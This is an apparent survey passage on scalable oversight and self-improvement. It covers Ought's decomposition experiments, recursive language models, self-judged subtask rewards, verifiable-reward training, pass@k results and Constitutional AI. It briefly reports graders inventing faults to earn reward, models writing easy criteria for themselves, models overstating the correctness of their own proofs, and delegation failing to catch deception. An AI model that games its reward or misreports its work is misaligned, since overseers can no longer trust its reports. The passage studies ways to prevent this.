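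Ought tried a looser arrangement with mathematics and programming puzzles. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. Participants solved four of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours in total. This is weak evidence against decomposition, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Other participants inherited errors from strangers, or tried to get as far as possible themselves when preparing the problem for the next person would have been more useful. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part.

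The organisation then moved from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces, which is closer to the task of oversight. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

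Without any argument, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. When arguments included subclaims and quotations, the system accepted 11 of 49 claims, 10 of which were true. It rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, for an accuracy of 69%. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, and the experiment was too small to show whether adding subclaims helped.

Even these results depended on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. Ought reached 69% accuracy with a rule chosen after seeing the data, under which a step passed if roughly the lowest estimate was above 23%. If a step instead passed when the median estimate was above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

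The tests stayed small because they took a lot of human time and the judges disagreed. Ought hoped to use trees five levels deep and to check claims about whole collections of books, but this experiment used only two levels and one-page reviews. The organisation later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant based on the same general idea.

### Models that divide their own tasks

Language models have since made large trees much cheaper to run, and they can also choose how to divide a task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with divisions that people design in advance. A fixed design is predictable and can include checks for known weaknesses, but it can't adapt to the question. A model can adapt, though it may skip a necessary step or add irrelevant ones. In many systems, people set the outline and the model fills in the details.

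Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose how to divide a long input. They store the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model at first sees only a description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up, and call a model on the pieces. A short loop can make thousands of these calls and store the replies for later steps. Deeper versions let the called models divide their pieces again.

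The researchers tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls. The scores below are percentages.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
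| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from letting the model use code to process the text. Many of these inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the documents stored in a file, scored 94% on the research questions, slightly more than any of the recursive versions. Separate calls helped more on the last two tasks, where the model had to interpret almost every entry. One level of calls raised the score on pairs by 14 points over code alone, and three levels raised it by 32.

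Further division did not always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the score on code repositories fell from 66% without calls to 44% with three levels of calls. The model often made errors in its code, and each additional level gave it more chances to make them.

How the problems were divided also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% directly and 50.6% with one level of calls. Most of the improvement came from logic and chess. In mathematics, its score fell from 26% to 5.6%, and in computer science from 40.4% to 11%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the scores rose to 32% in mathematics and 46% in computer science. These problems could be divided usefully, but the model did not reliably find a good way to divide them on its own.

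### Better answers and better supervision

Zhang and colleagues scored the final answers against known ones, so their results are evidence that decomposition improves performance. For supervision, a person would also need to use the parts to judge whether an answer is correct when nobody knows in advance. Running more calls does not make this easier, because a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, too many for anyone to review. A person could read the code and check a sample of the replies but might miss rare errors, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach.

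*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes closer to the supervision problem, because it covers how to train a model on subtasks that the model has invented itself. The environment can check whether the whole task succeeded, but this does not identify which subtasks went well. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write a list of weighted criteria before it delegates a subtask to another copy. After the copy finishes, the same model scores the work:

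score = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Here, g is 1 if the copy completed the subtask and 0 if it did not, each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is how well the work met that criterion, from 0 to 1. The total is the reward for the subtask. If two criteria have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a completed subtask scores 1 and 0.5 on them, the reward is 0.85.

A model that writes its own criteria could simply make them easy to meet. Lyu and colleagues therefore run the same subtask several times and have a program or an outside model decide which attempts succeeded. Training then penalises criteria that do not score a successful attempt above a failed one by a set margin, m:

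penalty = max(0, m − successful score + failed score)

With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.6 for a success and 0.5 for a failure would give a penalty of 0.1. A separate reward covers how the task is divided, and it is given only if the whole task succeeds. Each act of delegation then receives a reward equal to the fraction of the lowest-level subtasks that it led to, so one that led to 4 out of 10 would receive 0.4.

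The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters on two text games. In the game that required several agents to coordinate, its success rate was 65.1%, compared with 51.9% for a rival method in which an outside model judged every subtask. The rival method also needed 4.1 times as many calls to the outside model. Without training on checked outcomes, the trained model's criteria gave a success rate of only 51.1%. The reward for division raised average success by almost five percentage points in the coordination game but made no clear difference in the other, which was about crafting items.

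This shows that a model can do much of the judging of its own subtasks if something reliable checks some of them and the final result. In both games, a program could determine whether the whole task had succeeded, but the transit example has no such program. The method reduces the supervision needed where a reliable check already exists, but it does not provide one for tasks that humans cannot judge.

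The evidence that dividing a task into parts helps people judge the answer is much weaker. Wu and colleagues' labellers improved the model without reading whole books, but most of the resulting summaries were poor. Ought's judges could identify some false claims, but only under certain scoring rules. Subtask delegation failed to detect deception in a 2026 experiment.

### When the evidence is spread over the whole

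Part of the difficulty comes from the tasks. One of Ought's false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but no single short quotation did. Ought estimated that in cases like this, a quotation alone could make a claim seem more than 60% likely when the whole review made it less than 10% likely.

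Missing evidence caused similar problems. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice that nothing linked the excitement to the politics, and the expert arguing against the claim couldn't point this out because they could reply only with quotations. True claims could also fail if the review never stated them directly. For example, a review might spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film innovative without calling it innovative.

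Wu and colleagues found the same weakness when a model summarised novels. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarised this as a proposal of marriage, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. In a mystery, a detail may seem trivial until the last chapter, by which time the summaries have dropped it. Chapter summaries may also miss a growing love or resentment if each sign of it is too minor to include.

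Limiting what a model sees can also help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare models that solve each subproblem in a separate context with models that can see all the earlier work. In one example, a model must double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit each time, which gives 4, 6 and then 7. A model that sees all the earlier work might learn to copy a number that happened to match the answer in training, whereas a model that sees only the subproblem has to solve it. Both kinds did well on problems like those in training, but when the working became modestly longer, the models with full context failed and those with separate contexts stayed accurate.

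The argument applies when the correct answer to a subproblem depends only on how the subproblem is stated. Arithmetic meets this condition, but the request for the heroine's hand does not, because a model working on it in a separate context can't see the information it needs.

One possible remedy is a larger tree, which Ought expected to leave room for more nuance. Another is to divide the task differently depending on the question. When Wu and colleagues included a question at every step of the tree, they got correct answers to 29 of 100 questions about books and films, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. But they had to run the whole tree again for each question, and people often don't know what to ask until they have read the book.

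Another remedy is to give the model the whole book. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, enough for the average book in Wu and colleagues' training set. It could summarise the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* with the rest of the novel available, but a labeller who had only the passage could not tell whether "dance" was correct. Wu and colleagues suggested letting labellers consult the original text when a summary seemed confusing, but this would take more time and would not help with mistakes that seemed plausible.

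### Specialists who only rule answers out

Another approach leaves the task whole and divides the judgement between fields of expertise. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), specialists say only whether an answer belongs to their own field. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the illness is not heart disease. Each specialist can consider the entire case, so nobody has to reduce it to short quotations.

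The method needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers, and a specialist for each answer. For every question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether the specialist's own option is correct. A "yes" gives the answer. A "no" rules out one option, chosen at random from the wrong ones. On the questions with a "no", the researcher then calculates q, the share on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that answers wrongly has a 1 in K − 1 chance of choosing that option, which gives an estimate of its accuracy:

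accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Evaluators can estimate a model's accuracy on these questions without knowing any of the correct answers. With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Ruling out an option provides less information than naming the right one, so the estimate needs more labels. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A labels that each rule out an option, where K is the number of options and A is the model's true accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 80%, this is 3.5 labels. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

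In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, which is close to the 16-option case, a model had to identify a company's industry from a Japanese financial report. Its estimated accuracy was 19.4% using ordinary labels and 10.8% using labels that only ruled out industries, and the second estimate varied widely between samples. On medical abstracts, where the model was right about 70% of the time, the two estimates differed by less than two points. Combining a few ordinary labels with many labels that only ruled out options generally gave the steadiest results.

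Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising calls to a model. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the search.

Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these experiments from known correct answers rather than asking specialists, so every "no" was right. Real specialists would make mistakes, and their fields would overlap. The method would also struggle when a problem belongs to no single field. The researchers suggest using it to find software faults by asking engineers to rule out the components they are responsible for. But some faults arise only from how two components interact, so each engineer might correctly report that their own component works as designed.

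The transit question shows how much the method depends on the form of the task. It has only two options, so ruling one out would decide it. An engineer, an economist and a city planner could each assess part of a design, but none could reject it based on their own field alone unless it had a fatal flaw. Otherwise, someone would still have to weigh its cost, usefulness and risks together.

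## What does a model gain from training on its own improved answers?

Developers can get better answers than a single model call gives by dividing the task, putting useful material in the prompt, asking the same question many times, or having the model reason at length and checking its final answer. Fine-tuning the model on the results completes the cycle of amplification and distillation, often without anyone judging the answers. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human annotation, although it may still use a checker or a stronger model. These loops differ in where the better answers come from and in how wrong ones are kept out of the training data.

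### Prompt distillation

A language model often answers better with more text in front of it, such as instructions, worked examples or a manual. Prompt distillation, also known as context distillation, trains the model to answer as if that text were there when it isn't. The developer runs the model on many questions, x, with the extra text, C, in the prompt. The same model then trains to give those answers from x alone. More exactly, training reduces the difference between two sets of probabilities for the possible answers, y:

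p(y | C, x), from a fixed copy that sees the text

p_θ(y | x), from the copy in training, which does not

If a customer service assistant reads 3,000 tokens of product rules at the start of every conversation, distilling those rules into the model would save three billion tokens of reading over a million conversations. A set of principles for judging answers could be distilled in the same way, so that the model learns to apply them without seeing them.

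The extra text provides the amplification, and a person may have to write it only once. The basic method doesn't filter errors. If the model misapplies a rule in one answer out of twenty with the manual in the prompt, it will learn to misapply the rule about as often without the manual. It will also learn any mistakes in the manual. The trained model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Developers can add a filter where a program can check the answers, for example by discarding any that quote the wrong price.

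### Majority votes

Majority-vote training starts with questions that have no known answers. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The model then trains by imitating the answers that match the label or by receiving a reward for matching it. Repeated sampling is the amplification step, and agreement between samples is the only filter.

Take a question with two options that the model gets right 60% of the time. Out of five independent samples, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

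10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.32. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already leans towards, and the procedure has no way to tell the two questions apart. If training reproduced the accuracy of the vote exactly, and the developer repeated the process, the gap would widen quickly:

| | Before training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
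|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model tends to get right | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| Question the model tends to get wrong | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would stay at 50% while the model's answers became far more consistent. If 70% of the questions were of the first kind, where the right answer was the model's most likely answer to begin with, accuracy would rise from 54% to 68% after three rounds but could never pass 70%.

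The gain from 60% to 68% also assumes that the model is equally likely to be right on every question. In practice, samples from one model share its misconceptions, so their errors concentrate on the same questions. A model with an average accuracy of 60% might be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A majority vote over five samples would raise the 90% to 99% and lower the 30% to 16%, for an average of 58%, slightly worse than a single sample. Voting would have no effect if the model always gave the same answer to the same question.

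Voting works better when a question has many possible answers and the wrong answers rarely agree. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, trained only to predict text. A single answer was right 10% of the time, but the most common answer was right on 20 problems, or 17%. The model gave more than nine different answers per problem on average, so a correct answer could win with only a few votes. The correct answer appeared at least once on 36 problems, so voting failed to select it on 16 of them. In one of the four competition years, voting did slightly worse than a single sample. Zhang and colleagues did not train on the voted answers, so these figures measure only how accurate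 those answers would be as training labels.

### Reasoning that reaches a verified answer

If the developer has correct answers, or a program that can recognise them, agreement between samples is no longer needed as a filter. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, works like this:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
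2. A checker compares the answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests.
3. The developer discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that succeeded.
4. The new model tries again, on the same problems or on fresh ones.

Written reasoning and repeated attempts amplify the model, and the checker filters its output, much as the rules of Go do for AlphaGo Zero. People supply the problems and answers but don't have to write any reasoning. If the model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, it has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, that chance falls to 8%. A problem it never solves adds nothing to the training data.

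Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of check but also learns from failures. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

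If two out of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore gets no signal from the hardest problems, which are the ones it could learn the most from.

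A checker that looks only at the final answer will also pass bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. On a two-option question, about half of all guesses would pass. Guessing is a smaller problem when the answer is harder to guess. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) took school mathematics problems that a model almost always got wrong and read the solutions that reached the correct answer. On 24 of 25 such problems, at least one of these solutions used sound reasoning.

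Incomplete tests let through more errors. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) gave a model two examples of an edit to a piece of text, such as a name or a date, and asked for a short program that made the same edit. With 64 attempts, the model found a program that fitted both examples on 79% of the easier tasks, but it found one that also worked on new inputs for only 68%. Training on every program that fitted the two examples would have taught the model some wrong ones, so Strozzi kept only those that also passed hidden examples.

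### Graders that train on better judgements

A mathematical proof has no final answer to check, so a grader has to read the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a grader for its model of the same name. Experts labelled the first proofs, and automated labelling gradually replaced their work.

The experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader trained to write a list of faults followed by a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it could earn full reward for a correct low score while inventing the faults. The experts therefore also scored some of the grader's reports, and a second model learned from those scores to check whether the faults were real. Adding this check to the reward raised the reports'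 average quality from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model.

A third model learned to write proofs that the grader would score highly. As its proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new labels on exactly these proofs. Shao and colleagues produced them by reading each proof many times:

1. The grader writes several independent reports on the proof.
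2. For each report that finds faults, the checking model gives several verdicts, and the report counts only if most of them confirm the faults.
3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Anything else goes to an expert or is thrown away.

A few confirmed reports can outweigh many that found nothing, unlike in an ordinary vote. If a single reading had a 20% chance of catching an error, 16 independent readings would catch it 97% of the time. But if each reading also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 16 readings of a perfect proof would produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time, so the reports need checking. The procedure relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. If the grader never notices an error, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next grader trains on that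 label.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, because the search on each of the hardest problems began with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each proof, or 4,096 reports before any proof was revised.

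The reward also discouraged the model from overstating the quality of its proofs. The model had to assess each proof after writing it, and the proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. A proof that scored zero could still earn 0.24 if the model assessed it honestly, but it earned nothing if the model called it perfect. Before this change, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws.

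Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a grader without any human scores, using a form of prompt distillation. Their premise is that a model that misses the flaw in a solution can often find it when given a correct solution to compare. One copy of Qwen3-8B reads the problem, an attempted solution and the correct solution. A second copy reads only the problem and the attempt, then writes feedback. Training moves the second copy's probabilities for each next word towards those of the informed copy, and also rewards it for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt. Training it to imitate feedback written by the informed copy did not help. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because once the trained copy drifted away from such feedback, it was continuing texts unlike any it had learned from.

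In a test of the grader, a model revised its solution after each round of feedback, for up to 20 rounds. It solved 27.4% of hard mathematics problems with feedback from the trained grader and 20.6% with feedback from an untrained one. A model four times larger solved 17.8% without feedback, but it had only one attempt, so the two models did not use equal compute. On the hardest science questions, the share solved rose from 1.5% without feedback to 21% with the trained grader, but only to 2.1% with the untrained one.

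Training inside this loop also improved the model's unaided first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the grader's feedback. Its first attempts on the hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% correct to 47.7%, while the same amount of further ordinary training made no difference. Most of the gain did not require the trained grader. In a comparison that pooled the hard and hardest problems, first attempts were correct 23.7% of the time before the extra training, 29.8% after training with the model's own untrained feedback, and 31.2% after training with the trained grader's feedback. Every version still used known answers for the reward, and the trained grader also learned from full solutions. The method therefore needs problems that have already been solved, although the resulting grader can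 then work on others.

### Pass@k, and existing ability made reliable

A model that answers more questions correctly after such training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems that it could already solve with luck. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. If p is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, then for that problem:

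pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves one of them on 10% of attempts and the other on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but less useful to someone who can try 256 times and recognise a correct answer.

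Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards outperformed their base models when given one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

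Strozzi's experiment gives the same result for STaR. After two rounds of training, the model did better than its starting version when given 8 attempts and worse when given 64. This held in all four runs and on both easier and harder tasks. The second round also added less than the first. This is a small study of one four-billion-parameter model on one kind of task. Strozzi notes that a perfect checker that only rewards programs the model can already find may itself prevent anything new from appearing.

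Two studies from October 2026 used more attempts or larger models. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, pass@1 was most often higher and pass@1024 lower after training. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, both scores rose for the Qwen3 model.

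| Study and task | Few attempts: before → after | Many attempts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier text-editing tasks | 46.0% → 53.0% (8 attempts) | 68.0% → 61.5% (64 attempts) |
| Strozzi, harder text-editing tasks | 38.0% → 46.0% (8) | 57.5% → 52.5% (64) |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME, 4 billion parameters | 10.3% → 19.8% (1) | 61.6% → 61.4% (256) |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME, 8 billion parameters | 19.8% → 28.3% (1) | 68.3% → 66.8% (256) |
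| Cheng and colleagues, BoxNet, 14 billion parameters | 3.8% → 9.9% (1) | 34.0% → 51.0% (1,024) |

Some of the improvement in single attempts comes from small changes to the text. Zhang and colleagues had the smaller base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's next word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models' preferred choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. But when a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" at certain points, in imitation of another of the trained model's habits, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%.

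Smaller studies fit the same account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model began to get right after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models did much better than untrained ones with up to 64 attempts, but that their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The models already contained most of the facts, and training made them easier to retrieve.

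### When training reaches new problems

The main opposing result is ProRL (Liu et al., 2025). Strozzi describes it as reinforcement learning run for thousands of steps on varied tasks, with measures to keep the model from settling too early on a few solutions. It raised pass@k at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved some problems on which the base model always failed. Strozzi objects that a score of zero may only reflect a small sample. In the text-editing experiment, some categories with three to five tasks scored zero at first, but scored between 5% and 38% when Strozzi measured more tasks of the same kind.

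That objection is harder to apply to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). Its four-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after training in stages. If that means 128 failures on each of the 100 test puzzles, the average chance of success before training was probably below 1 in 4,000 per attempt. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller effect in a model that navigates mazes from images. On mazes with two turns, the base model scored zero even with 512 attempts, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time.

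Cheng and colleagues explain how the same process can produce both sets of results. They treat solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and show mathematically that training can change coverage just by making some strategies more common and others rarer. A strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. If training makes it a hundred times more common, it is almost certain to appear, even though the model could already use it before training. But if the rewarded strategies do not suit a problem, training can suppress the ones that would have solved it.

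Their own comparison of solutions shows both changes. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's attempts at that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked a strategy, since one it used 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of such samples.

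No finite number of attempts can prove that a model lacked an ability. This limit matters less in practice than the dispute suggests, because a solution that appears once in a million attempts is useless to anyone who cannot make and check that many. A more useful question is whether training narrows what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts, and the answer depends on the method. *CurveRL* (2026) changed how much weight training gives to different problems, and its models beat their base models at every number of attempts in 9 of 10 comparisons, while models trained with ordinary GRPO fell behind. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model partway through its initial training. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent.

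Training on outside information is the most dependable way to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from a stronger one outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues needed much less help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model very rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, whereas it fell by half a point with reinforcement learning alone. In Christiano and colleagues' original experiments, the outside information came from the decomposer.

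The largest model in these pass@k comparisons had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and almost all the training used problems whose answers a program could check. For a question like which of two transit systems to choose, a developer has no such check and no stronger model to consult. The only training signals left are votes, written guidance and a model acting as grader, and each can make a mistaken leaning more consistent as easily as a correct one.

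## Can a model's judgement replace human labels?

When no program can check an answer, a developer can ask another language model to judge it. AI feedback, also called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), uses the RLHF procedure but gets the comparisons or scores from a model. People write instructions for the judge instead of judging every pair of answers themselves.

### Constitutional AI

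Anthropic developed the best-known early version. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels on harm. They wrote a separate set of 16 short principles for each of two training stages and called the principles a constitution.

The first stage gives the model better answers to imitate. It starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it tends to go along with harmful requests.

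1. The model answers a request designed to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers add an instruction to identify what is wrong with the answer, using a principle drawn at random. The model writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite its answer. The new answer advises against hacking.
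4. The model critiques and revises the new answer under another random principle, for four revisions in total.

A pretrained model then learns to give the revised answers from the request alone. In iterated amplification's terms, critique and revision amplify the model, and fine-tuning distils the result. The researchers used 182,831 harmful requests, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. The training data also included answers to ordinary requests, to keep the model useful.

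The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later ones brought smaller gains. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

### From a principle to a label

The second stage is RLHF with a model as the rater instead of a person. The model from the first stage generates two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, a principle drawn at random from the second set, and the two answers, marked A and B. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The prompt stops just before the letter of the chosen answer, so the researchers can read the probability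 that the feedback model assigns to each letter.

Language models express these probabilities as logarithms. Suppose A has a log-probability of −0.36 and B has −1.20:

e^−0.36 ≈ 0.698 and e^−1.20 ≈ 0.301

label for A = 0.698 / (0.698 + 0.301) ≈ 0.70

label for B = 0.301 / (0.698 + 0.301) ≈ 0.30

Dividing by the sum removes the small probability that the model would have continued with something other than A or B. A reward model then trains on these labels. Under the formula used in RLHF, a label of 0.70 fits best when A's score is about 0.85 points above B's. If the label were rounded up to 1, training would keep pushing the two scores apart, because no gap would be large enough to match it. Bai and colleagues found that the unrounded labels worked much better.

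The researchers also had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This improved its judgement, but the reasoning usually ended by favouring one answer so clearly that the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. So they limited the labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, which turned 0.98 into 0.60. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers who talked to the finished assistants found the ones trained on AI feedback less harmful than the ones trained on human labels for harm. The new assistants also explained their objections to a request, whereas the older ones often gave a stock refusal. The comparison was not quite even, because the raters who produced the human labels had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded refusals. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer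 an answer that engaged with the request if both were equally harmless. Developers wanted written principles so that they could change the standard like this by editing a few sentences and rerunning the feedback model, instead of collecting tens of thousands of human labels again.

Bai and colleagues sometimes had to edit the principles. Assistants trained for too long became harsh towards users, or told most of them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

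### What people still supply

People still wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and many of the harmful requests. They also supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which the researchers combined with 182,831 harmlessness labels from the feedback model. Crowdworkers then made over 18,000 comparisons to test the results.

The 32 principles contain very little information compared with the labels they replaced, and the model's prior supplied most of the rest. The principles mention kinds of harm, such as racist or dangerous content, but the feedback model has to judge what counts as racist or dangerous in a particular conversation. It can do this only because it was trained on a great deal of human writing that uses those words. A model that had learned a different meaning of "ethical" would produce different labels from the same constitution, and the reward model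 would learn them just as readily.

If the labels depend on what the judge already understands, a more capable model should be a better judge. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of answers, having chosen the better answer in each pair themselves. Larger models picked that answer more often, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

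### From preference labels to rubrics

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and found that the two gave comparable results for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback improved on ordinary fine-tuning even when the labels came from a model the same size as the one being trained, or from an exact copy of it. Leaving out the reward model and having a language model score each answer during training worked better than the usual procedure.

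In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model using its own scores for its answers. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them out of five. The judging prompt, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), gives one point for a relevant answer, another if it deals with a substantial part of the question, and a third if it covers the basics in a useful way. Training made the high-scoring answers more likely relative to the low-scoring ones, and the new model judged the next round. After three rounds, the model was better at judging its own answers, and it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another model picks the better answer.

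The existing methods did poorly in mathematics, however, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). This may be partly because a model that can't solve a problem often can't tell whether its solution is right.

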